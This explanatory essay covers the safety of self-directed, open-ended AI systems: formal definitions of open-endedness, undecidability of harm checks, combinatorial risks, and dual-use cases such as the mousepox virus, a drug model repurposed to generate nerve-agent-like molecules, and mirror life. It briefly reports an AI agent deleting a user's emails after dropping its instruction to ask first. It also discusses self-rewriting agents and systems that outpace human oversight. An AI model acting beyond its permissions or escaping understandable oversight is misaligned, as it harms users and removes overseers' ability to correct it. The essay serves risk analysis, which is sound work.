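# Defending against the unforeseen effects of ideas produced by self-directed learning systems

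## What is a self-directed learning system with unrestricted exploration?

A learning system is a computer program that improves through data or experience instead of following rules a programmer has written out in full. Most learning systems work on a problem people set for them. A self-directed one also picks problems for itself and keeps going after solving the first. It explores by trying options with unknown results to learn from them. Its exploration is unrestricted if nobody has ruled out any class of options in advance.

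The outputs may be designs, programs, proofs, policies or hypotheses, and the usual word for any single one is artifact. Many artifacts are ideas, in the sense that they have effects in the world only when a person or a machine acts on them. (A design for a bridge carries no traffic.)

Research on these systems began in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in software. Machine-learning researchers have since taken it up as "open-endedness". How to keep the results safe is a newer question with few settled answers.

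### Directed and open-ended search

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes directed search from open-ended search. In directed search, the designer writes a formal objective, and the program adjusts itself to score higher on it. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions under which new things keep appearing and hopes that some will be good.

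A self-directed learning system with unrestricted exploration is like a cook who has a full larder and one instruction, to keep making dishes unlike any made before. After a year, the cook may have produced a new way of preserving fish, forty inedible sauces and something that makes customers ill, and the restaurant's owner could not have predicted these results at the start. If the owner had asked for a taller soufflé instead, the cook could have measured each attempt and built on the tall ones, and the owner would have known from the first day that the result would be a soufflé.

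People put up with unrestricted exploration because the steps towards a hard goal often look nothing like the goal, and a search that rewards only resemblance to the goal discards those steps. POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that must cross them, is a small example. By moving walkers from one course to another, it produced some that could cross courses on which direct training had failed. Ecoffet and colleagues also cite the history of their own field, where the promise of deep neural networks was unclear to most researchers for many years.

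### A definition

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the most widely used formal definition. Under this definition, a system is open-ended if its outputs stay new to an observer but become more predictable as the observer studies more of them.

The formal version needs a system $S$ that produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on, and an observer $O$ who watches. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer has a statistical model that predicts any later artifact $X_T$. A loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far that prediction misses, and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. The system shows novelty if

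$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, choose any future artifact, and a still less predictable one is waiting further on. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact stays fixed and the observer's knowledge grows. Whichever artifact one picks, an observer who has studied more of its predecessors predicts it better. Some made-up losses show the two conditions together:

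| Artifacts studied so far | Loss on artifact 40 | Loss on artifact 60 | Loss on artifact 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Novelty is the rise along each row, and learnability is the fall down each column. Learnability is a strict condition, because studying each additional artifact has to improve the prediction of every later one. Hughes and colleagues therefore also offer a looser version, in which more study may make a prediction worse, as long as the probability of this stays below some small number.

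The choice of loss determines what counts as "interesting", a word that doesn't appear in the formulas. For example, a research student who reads another laboratory's papers to predict the next one will pay attention to the method and ignore the font. The observer has to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could call any system open-ended by ignoring its output and inventing something better.

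A noisy television shows why both conditions, novelty and learnability, are needed. Suppose the screen displays uniform random noise. Watching helps at first, because the observer's model approaches the noise's true statistics. Once the model has reached them, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The observer still can't guess the next frame exactly, but the average loss has stopped changing, so the noise is no longer novel. Now suppose that someone occasionally switches the television to an arbitrary new pattern. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the television isn't learnable, because past patterns carry no information about the next and a viewer who has seen a thousand predicts no better than one who has seen ten. Programs rewarded only for surprise do get stuck watching sources of random noise, which is a practical reason to require more than surprise.

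Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine three observers of the same system, which designs aircraft. A mouse finds each design new but will never grasp the principles behind any of them, so the system is not learnable for the mouse. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised too, but each design she studies makes the next easier to follow, so the system is open-ended for her. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aeronautics understands every design and finds none of them new, so the system is not open-ended for the alien.

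### When people can no longer learn from it

A system can therefore stop being open-ended for people without changing. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. An average player finds its games surprising at first, but later finds them so strange that studying them no longer improves the player's own game. From then on, AlphaZero is not open-ended for that player. An observer with a larger memory, which could be another machine, might keep learning long after every human had stopped.

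A system whose artifacts people can no longer understand is not open-ended under this definition, but it goes on producing them. Hughes and colleagues warn that such a system may be unsafe, since people cannot give informed oversight to a system whose artifacts they don't understand. They hold that any open-ended system worth building should be able to help its human observers understand what it produces. That is a sensible standard for builders, but it doesn't protect people from a system built without meeting it, and people should worry most about being unable to understand what such a system produces.

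The definition also concerns only prediction. An observer could learn to forecast what sort of proof will come next and still be unable to tell whether a given proof is correct or how anyone could use it. The definition doesn't require a wide search either. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, meets it because it kept finding strategies that beat experts who had studied its previous ones, yet it can only place stones on a board. Open-endedness in this sense is therefore separate from unrestricted exploration, and effects are hardest to foresee when a system has both. An open-ended system may also leave large gaps within its own domain. For example, other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

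This definition is disputed. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on agents that rewrite themselves, requires artifacts of increasing complexity and no fixed objective, and the formulas above require neither. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated world of language-model agents, raises a more serious objection. Most definitions require the researcher to choose beforehand which features to measure, but an open-ended system may produce novelty in features nobody thought to include. A loss fixed in advance has the same problem. The definition by Hughes and colleagues is still the most precise available, and safety researchers have begun to build on it, including Sheth, Wehner and colleagues in *Position* (2026).

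### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues describe three levels of what drives a system with no fixed objective. The top level is the designer's ideal objective, which is what the designer actually wants, including the unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt. Below it are the explicit incentives, the pressures that the designer writes into the algorithm. In directed search, these closely follow the ideal objective, so someone who wants a good image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer has to guess which pressures will lead to enough invention for something desirable to appear among the products. When those products are themselves agents that learn, they acquire agent incentives, meaning whatever they end up pursuing.

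Biological evolution is an example. Suppose it had a designer who wanted beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to that goal, yet it led to human beings. Humans do not devote themselves to reproduction. They feel hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction in the environment where they evolved, but they also invented birth control. Hunger once helped keep people alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

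The outcome can therefore differ from what the designer wanted for two reasons. The designer may choose the wrong pressures, or the agents may acquire drives that no longer produce the intended behavior once their surroundings change. In directed search the designer at least specifies the product, whereas here the designer is more like a regulator who sets the rules of an economy and waits to see what people will sell.

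Ecoffet and colleagues do not treat every such gap as a fault. Much of what people value, such as justice or love, exists because humans departed from evolution's incentive, and a designer might likewise want agents to depart from theirs. This conflicts with the usual approach in AI safety, which tries to align a system's goals with human ones. Human evolution is weak evidence for the idea, because it is a single example and the people judging its success are products of it.

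### How far present systems meet the definition

A language model on its own fails the test because it learned from a fixed body of text. An observer who could model that text would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output, though a human reader with an ordinary memory might never reach that point. Better candidates put a language model inside a loop that generates, tests and keeps outputs.

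Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, rank such systems from L0 to L3 by who supplies the concepts and the standard of success. Systems that evolve programs are at L1, because people fix both. Automated research agents such as The AI Scientist are at L2, because they explore hypotheses and experiments but are still given their domain, tools and standard of success. An L3 system would invent its own concepts and revise its own standards, and Cao and Yang find no current system that clearly does so. Their ranking is a more useful guide to how much people still decide than the Hughes test, which uses novelty and learnability. AlphaGo passes that test, but it would rank well below L3 because its rules and way of winning are fixed.

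People specify a great deal in program-evolving systems. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs, and the better-scoring ones become the parents of the next generation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the scorer as a deterministic piece of code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, reports that the user also writes the problem statement and supplies a first program, and that experts spent many months working out which goals would steer the system to valid solutions.

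These systems' output is also less novel than their best scores suggest. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks. About 30% of the lines of code they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edit was adjusting a numerical constant. In a typical run, the score jumped once, by luck, and then stayed flat. A system with an endless supply of novelty would not behave this way, although the study doesn't test open-endedness directly because each run lasted only 100 steps on a fixed task.

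Self-modifying agents come closer in one respect, because they revise the searcher itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a research agent rewrite its own code for eight days. It kept seven of its 99 proposed rewrites, and its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. People had chosen the tasks, the grade and the rule for keeping a rewrite, so this was still directed search, though over the agent's own code. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of self-rewriting coding agents, but they cannot change its exploration procedure. Some later systems let agents rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls those systems "fully open-ended" for that reason. By the definition above, that freedom is not enough, because such a system could still keep repeating itself.

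Some recent agents are given much less specific goals. *Infinity Machine* (2026) presents a research agent that can search real data without a score to maximise, and that changes its own controlling code subject to checks. In *RSI-Env* (2026), agents received a general goal of improving themselves and no benchmark feedback. One raised its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 65.2% to 73.2%, while its accuracy on a test of factual recall fell to 77.2%. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study in telecommunications, concludes that such research works best with human "directing" and still needs some "babysitting". The agents in *TerraLingua* have no set objective, but they operate in a simulation.

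Sheth and colleagues conclude that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and that current agents lie on a continuum from static models to open-ended ones. That seems right. Systems now generate and test ideas largely automatically, while people still mostly choose the problem and how to measure success. The looser briefs of 2026 are starting to leave part of that choice to the systems.

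### Harm from exploring and harm from ideas

Such a system can do damage in two ways, and they call for different defences. The first is harm from exploring, where the trial itself does the damage. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that tests a new way of moving and breaks itself. The system learns that the option was bad only by taking it. Sheth and colleagues cite a software agent that began deleting a user's emails after its memory management had discarded an instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. (Strictly, that agent was carrying out a task rather than exploring, but the damage came from an action in the same way.)

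Harm from an idea comes later, through someone who uses it. A system that looks for useful molecules inside a sealed computer may harm nothing while it runs, and then print the formula of a poison. Sheth and colleagues describe this kind of harm when they write of discoveries that enable dangerous biological agents. Sealing off the computer helps greatly against harm the system does while it runs, because a simulated robot damages nothing when it falls over. It helps against harm from ideas only until somebody reads the output. After that, the result depends on the reader's aims and competence, and on whoever the reader tells.

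The two can also occur together. Hughes and colleagues warn that dual-use findings, which can serve harmful as well as helpful ends, become more dangerous when the system acts immediately in its environment. If a system acts on its ideas as soon as it has them, no one else has time to review them first.

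## Why can the effects of a new idea not be listed in advance?

There are four reasons to think that nobody can write a complete list of what a new idea could do. Such a list would make a reviewer's job easy, because they could reject the ideas with harmful effects and release the rest. The reasons come from machine learning, the philosophy of history, the theory of computation and simple counting. Some are stronger than others, and all of them allow that people can still foresee some effects.

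### Unpredictable artifacts and unpredictable harm

Sheth and colleagues start from the novelty condition, under which an observer whose knowledge stays fixed will always find a later artifact that is less predictable. They assume that a lower loss means a higher probability under the observer's model, and conclude that the observer will always give some later artifact a lower probability on average.

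That step does not always hold, because the average loss and the average probability given to what appears can rise together. Suppose an observer thinks the next artifact is equally likely to be any of ten designs. For the artifact after that, the observer gives one design a probability of one half and divides the other half equally among 500 others. Let the loss be minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the design that appears. If the observer's probabilities are right, the average loss rises from 2.3 to 3.8, and the average probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The error matters little, because the loss alone is enough to capture what "hard to predict" means here.

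To get from artifacts to harm, Sheth and colleagues let $h(X_T) \ge 0$ stand for the harm that artifact $X_T$ does. If $M_t$ is the observer's model after $t$ artifacts, the estimated risk is

$$R_t(X_T) = \mathbb{E}[h(X_T) \mid M_t].$$

An artifact is acceptably safe at time $t$ if this risk is no higher than some threshold $\epsilon$. Safety certification fails over time if

$$\exists\, t < T < T':\quad R_t(X_T) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(X_{T'}) > \epsilon.$$

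A system can produce one artifact that passes and a later one that fails. Suppose $h$ counts injuries and the threshold is 0.01. If the system's 50th molecule has an estimated risk of 0.002 and its 500th has an estimated risk of 0.3, a certificate based on the 50th is no use for the 500th.

Both risks in the formula have the same subscript $t$, so the same observer estimates both with the same knowledge. That observer already expects trouble from the later artifact. It would be worse if the observer accepted an artifact that they would have rejected after learning more, which means $R_t(X_T) \le \epsilon$ but $R_{t'}(X_T) > \epsilon$ for some later $t'$. The formula leaves out this case, although it best fits the word "unforeseen".

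Neither failure follows from novelty alone. A system that invents knitting patterns may surprise its observer for ever, but if no possible pattern hurts anyone, $h$ is always zero and so is the risk. (Sheth and colleagues concede something similar about a parallel formula for alignment, which needs a notion of human values as well as novelty.)

The result of an artifact can be predictable even when the artifact itself is not, including where harm is possible. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner at chess can predict who will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues note that AlphaGo won with moves that human professionals would have been unlikely to choose.

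The spectator can predict the winner because the grandmaster's aim is known. Sheth and colleagues point out that a fixed reward similarly helps a forecaster predict the results of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. An open-ended system has no such fixed aim. A forecaster might instead rely on frequencies, like an insurer who can't tell which houses will burn down but knows roughly how many will. But frequencies are a good guide only while new cases resemble old ones.

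The argument would hold if the observer's loss measured the error in predicting harm, because novelty would then mean that harm keeps getting harder to predict. The definition lets the observer choose such a loss, but the argument also requires evidence that a given system is novel in that respect, which Sheth and colleagues don't provide. Their argument therefore holds for systems that can produce something dangerous and whose surprises concern the features that make it dangerous. This is likely true of molecule design but not of knitting.

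### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, had reached a similar conclusion about human discovery in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against thinkers, such as Marx, who claimed to have found the laws by which history develops. Popper called such theories "historicism". He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.

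The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Popper's reason for it, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the argument with Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population trends and finite resources. Malthus could not take into account what people would later learn about growing food and managing land.

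Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper only defines future knowledge as knowledge people don't have now, which doesn't show that there will be any. The essay compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains a question the students can't answer. The essay accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably continue, but treats this as a conjecture from past experience.

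The objection is logically correct, but it matters less for an open-ended system, which by definition must keep surprising its observers. This definition provides most of what Popper's argument lacks, but not all of it, because a surprising artifact isn't necessarily knowledge.

Popper admitted that his remark was not a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he argued at greater length that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. This leaves open whether a bigger machine could predict a smaller one's results, perhaps by running a copy of it faster. But then the bigger machine would have had the idea first, and its overseers would face the same question.

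People can often predict the outline of a discovery. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. An outline can be enough to estimate effects. For example, a health minister doesn't need a vaccine's formula to work out roughly how many deaths a vaccine of a given effectiveness would prevent. Popper also allowed predictions about what will happen under stated conditions. A useful prediction of this kind is "If a system finds a fast way to factor large numbers, much of today's encryption will fail." But his argument rules out a complete list, because it would need an entry for every idea that nobody has had yet.

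### No general test for harm

Popper's argument no longer applies to an idea once the system has printed it, because the reviewer can then examine the whole idea. If the idea is a computer program, the theory of computation still limits what the reviewer can predict. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint of a 2021 journal article, argues that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. A yes-or-no question that no procedure can answer correctly in every case is called "undecidable".

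Their proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that this is undecidable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuition for results of this kind. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a program would behave well. An opponent could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if it passes and behaves perfectly if it fails, so the verdict would be wrong either way.

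The proof for harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and correctly answers whether a given program will harm people on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and ask whether T ever stops on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I with no connection to the outside world. If that run ever ends, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
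4. The isolated run hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm if T stops and does none if T runs for ever.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, which would solve the halting problem. Since nobody can solve it, Harm cannot exist.

Running the program to see what happens is no substitute. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a very simple abstract machine, with only six states besides the one in which it stops, that runs for more than $10^{36534}$ steps before stopping. Inside HaltHarm, that machine would look harmless for longer than any laboratory will exist. (One may reasonably worry less about harm that arrives so late.)

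A more general result, Rice's theorem of 1953, covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) stresses in a single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that the theorem is about what a program does, not how it is written. Anyone can check, for example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

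These results show that no procedure can be right about every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues holds only for arbitrary programs. A reviewer can still approve a four-line program that adds two numbers and stops. The reviewer can also answer "don't know" and reject every doubtful program, though this means rejecting some good ones.

Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build systems that people can check, rather than try to check arbitrary ones. A designer starts with a few components that are proven to behave well, and joins them only in ways that preserve that behaviour. These components can form infinitely many programs, all with the same guarantee. For example, an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input is $L$ bits long, someone could in principle try all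 $2^L$ inputs and judge each output. This soon becomes infeasible as $L$ grows, because 300 bits already allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ inputs. Real computers have finite memory, but checking every memory state is also infeasible, since one megabit can be in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different states.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method, filtering the outputs. A program called a judge tests whether each output is acceptable and replaces those it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any system that always finishes running. But it assumes that someone has written the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty. The reviewer of a new idea doesn't have a reliable judge of its effects.

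A self-directed system is harder to check because it runs in a loop. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of steps can, in principle, be checked. That guarantee disappears when the same model runs inside an agent that keeps calling it, because nothing ensures that the agent will ever stop. Limiting the loop to a set number of rounds restores the guarantee.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions can help with the machines they worry about. Formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification, works for narrow tasks such as train scheduling, but a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as its input. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a certificate may no longer hold after a system modifies itself, because no general procedure can determine whether the modified system will also be safe. On this view, a lasting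 certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion is too strong for restricted systems. A system that can rewrite itself only into programs made of proven parts could keep changing indefinitely and keep its certificate. The restriction would rule out some exploration, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality. The undecidability argument therefore applies much more to unrestricted exploration than to open-endedness.

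The argument also concerns programs that do harm by running, but whether the formula for a poison hurts anyone depends on who reads it and what else they know.

### Harmless ideas that combine

Suppose a hospital publishes patient records without names but with dates of birth and postcodes, to help researchers. A town publishes a list of its residents with names, dates of birth and postcodes, to help local historians. A reader who has both can match many patients to their names and learn their illnesses, which neither publication reveals alone. A careful reviewer who examined only one of them could still miss the harm.

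Sheth and colleagues describe the same problem among agents, models and tools, where each part may behave well and the parts may still do harm together. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. A collection of $n$ ideas contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples:

| Ideas | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

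Suppose that no single idea or pair of ideas does harm, but one in every million combinations of three does. A system that has produced 100 ideas will have about 0.16 harmful combinations on average, so probably none. After 1,000 ideas, the average is 166. A reviewer working nonstop and spending one minute on each of the 166 million combinations would need 316 years.

A fair objection is that most combinations are nonsense. A sensible reviewer would check only ideas that bear on each other and would skip a pair such as a cheese recipe and a theorem about prime numbers. The numbers show how fast the checking grows, but the rate of one in a million is made up, and the real rate of harm could be far lower.

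But the table also understates the reviewer's problem, because it counts only the system's own ideas. A new idea can combine with anything that anyone already knows, including secrets, and with discoveries that haven't been made yet. The reviewer can't list those future discoveries, for the reason Popper gave. An idea that is harmless when it is released can therefore become dangerous ten years later, when someone combines it with a new discovery.

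People also respond to ideas, and to forecasts about them. McDonough argues that Marx helped to defeat his own prediction of a revolution, because his published account of capitalism's internal faults showed capitalists what they needed to repair to avoid one. A published warning about a software weakness can likewise lead people to fix it, or to exploit it before the fix arrives, and a reviewer would have to foresee who acts first. Waiting to find out is also risky, because once the effects are clear, the idea may be too well established to control. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

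### Do the good and bad effects cancel out?

Even if nobody can list all the effects of a new idea, a complete list may not be necessary. Unforeseen benefits might balance unforeseen harms, and people could then judge the idea by the effects they do foresee.

Philosophers have debated this reply for actions in general. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The help changes other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then an effect of the help, so the effects do not die away like ripples on a pond.

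The actual effects do not fully cancel out either. Suppose each effect is worth +1 or −1, decided by a coin flip. After 100 effects, the total is on average about 8 away from zero, and after 10,000 it is about 80 away, because the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will turn out better.

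Greaves does defend a weaker version, about expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. If both get the same probability, the possibility of a dictator does not affect which act has the higher expected value.

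James Lenman had objected to this kind of reasoning in 2000 because it needs a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf of single-coloured books. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten different colours, including red. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. People sensibly rely on narrower versions when they give a coin of unknown bias an even chance of heads, or when they interpret medical trials.

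Publishing a theorem might make a reader miss a bus, which could change events centuries later, but withholding it might do the same. A reviewer can ignore effects like these because they are equally plausible either way.

The reply fails under three conditions that Greaves sets out. There are reasons to expect one act's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than another's, there are also reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The usual estimate of its value counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. Saving those children also changes the size of the population, which may have larger effects than those in the estimate. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and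 being unsure which are stronger does not justify treating them as equally strong.

Dual-use ideas usually meet these conditions. A better method of designing proteins gives people reason to expect both new medicines and new poisons. The first expectation rests on evidence about drug development, and the second on evidence about the aims and skills of poisoners. The two are therefore not symmetrical, and the effects that do cancel out are mostly ones nobody was worried about.

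Even this limited role for cancellation is disputed. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Greaves tentatively suggests that a person facing a complex case should keep a set of probability estimates instead of settling on one. Suppose a laboratory has two estimates that the evidence supports equally well. Publishing an idea has an expected value of +10 on one estimate and −50 on the other, and withholding it has a value of zero on both. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so the laboratory may either publish or withhold. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on any estimate, so it forbids both publishing and withholding.

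## Has harmless research produced dangerous findings that nobody was looking for?

Harmless research has accidentally produced a dangerous finding at least once. Two Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations made a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. It was closely related to the smallpox virus, which had killed enormous numbers of people. Two later cases are just as alarming, but neither is a pure case of an unforeseen effect. In one, a drug company deliberately made its software search for poisons as a test. In the other, a group of biologists warned against an organism that nobody had built.

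People chose the problem in all three cases, so the cases are indirect evidence about systems that choose their own problems. Digital evolution, in which programs mutate and compete inside a computer, provides more direct evidence. It has surprised researchers many times, mostly without hurting anyone.

### The mousepox experiment

Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice, which sometimes multiply into plagues in Australia. They modified the virus that causes mousepox, but according to *Dual-use decision making*, the modified virus killed all the mice with no immunity, all the vaccinated mice, and 60% of those with genetic resistance. A 2001 press report, reprinted by the campaign site GMWatch as *Killer virus sparks bioweapon fears*, claims that the virus killed every mouse it infected. This is an exaggeration, since 40% of the resistant mice survived.

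Mousepox doesn't affect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which no longer circulates. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that smallpox killed more people in the 20th century than all wars combined. People feared that somebody might bring smallpox back with the same modification and that the smallpox vaccine would then fail too, though an experiment on mice can't show whether it would.

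The danger therefore came mainly from the idea, which no secure laboratory could contain after publication.

The experimenters could hardly miss the deaths of vaccinated mice, and anybody who knew poxviruses could easily see that a finding about mousepox might also apply to smallpox. By 2001, when the paper appeared, the press and the government had taken up the danger. Ken Alibek, once second-in-command of the civilian branch of the Soviet germ-warfare programme, said publicly that the work was relevant to smallpox.

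The Australian government concluded that publishing was safer than keeping quiet, largely because other honest researchers might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how much worse it could become. This is a good argument only if other laboratories were likely to have the same accident. Otherwise, the paper mostly informed people who would repeat the work on purpose. Nobody had figures for how many researchers might repeat it by accident or how many people might do so deliberately.

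*Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' concern with dual use in biology to this experiment. Later in 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. The letters made the threat of biological attack much less hypothetical, though they had nothing to do with mousepox.

### A drug model that looked for poisons

The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals has a program called MegaSyn that proposes molecules for new drugs. The company normally uses toxicity data to steer away from dangerous side effects. In 2021, it received an invitation to Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series on how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, wondered what would happen if the program favoured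 toxic molecules instead.

The researchers ran the program overnight. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* confirms the commonly quoted figures of 40,000 substances in less than six hours of machine time. The substances included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that "thousands" of the molecules resembled VX and had even higher predicted toxicity.

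Nobody made any of these molecules. Some of the predictions are presumably wrong, and nobody can tell from the list which ones. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, therefore concludes that the test showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but did not show that the new molecules are poisonous. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational details.

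Brackmann and colleagues' assessment is less alarming than the headlines. They point out that a known chemical weapons agent would be easier to make than a new one, and that the international ban covers new agents too. They are not entirely independent, because they help run the conference and one of them, Cédric Invernizzi, co-wrote the 2022 warning. But those ties would more likely lead them to exaggerate the danger than to play it down.

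Ekins and Urbina had asked for the poisons in this case, so the poisons were not an unforeseen effect. It was surprising how little it took to produce them, and that a company that worked with toxicity data hadn't thought of doing so until it received an invitation. Brackmann and colleagues find this kind of oversight common, because researchers have a beneficial result in mind and the harmful use often isn't obvious to them. Being asked "What harm could your research do?" led many of the conference's speakers to see their work differently. Asking the question takes almost no effort, but it helps only if somebody can think of the answer.

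Ekins and Urbina had to decide to reverse the criterion in their test, but a self-directed system that revised its own standards of success, which Cao and Yang call L3, could make such a change without anyone deciding on it.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions, and these mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist of such molecules throughout, but none exists.

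A few scientists hoped to build a mirror cell eventually. Some of those who later warned against the idea explain in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that the motives were curiosity and the prospect of using mirror cells to produce mirror drugs. Many also expected mirror life to be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that Ed Regis and George Church wrote enthusiastically about it in their book *Regenesis* (2012), and that early supporters thought it would not affect other life or catch infections from it.

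The property that made mirror life look safe is also the main reason to fear it. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. If ordinary life can't interact with a mirror bacterium, it may also be unable to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium could escape from a laboratory, cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems. Several of them had previously considered making mirror organisms a long-term goal. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that their own analysis changed their minds.

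Twelve years passed between *Regenesis* and the warning. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants linked to mirror life, according to Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'*. The delay didn't cause any harm, because the technology was so far off. The warning estimated in 2024 that it was still at least a decade away, and *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post from the same month, put it decades away unless AI or something else speeds up biology.

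Not everyone accepts the warning in full. Dr Perrin, an immunologist, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the report should have discussed in more depth how the immune system could respond and which existing drugs might work. A mirror bacterium would also find fewer usable nutrients. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news, British government advisers said that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

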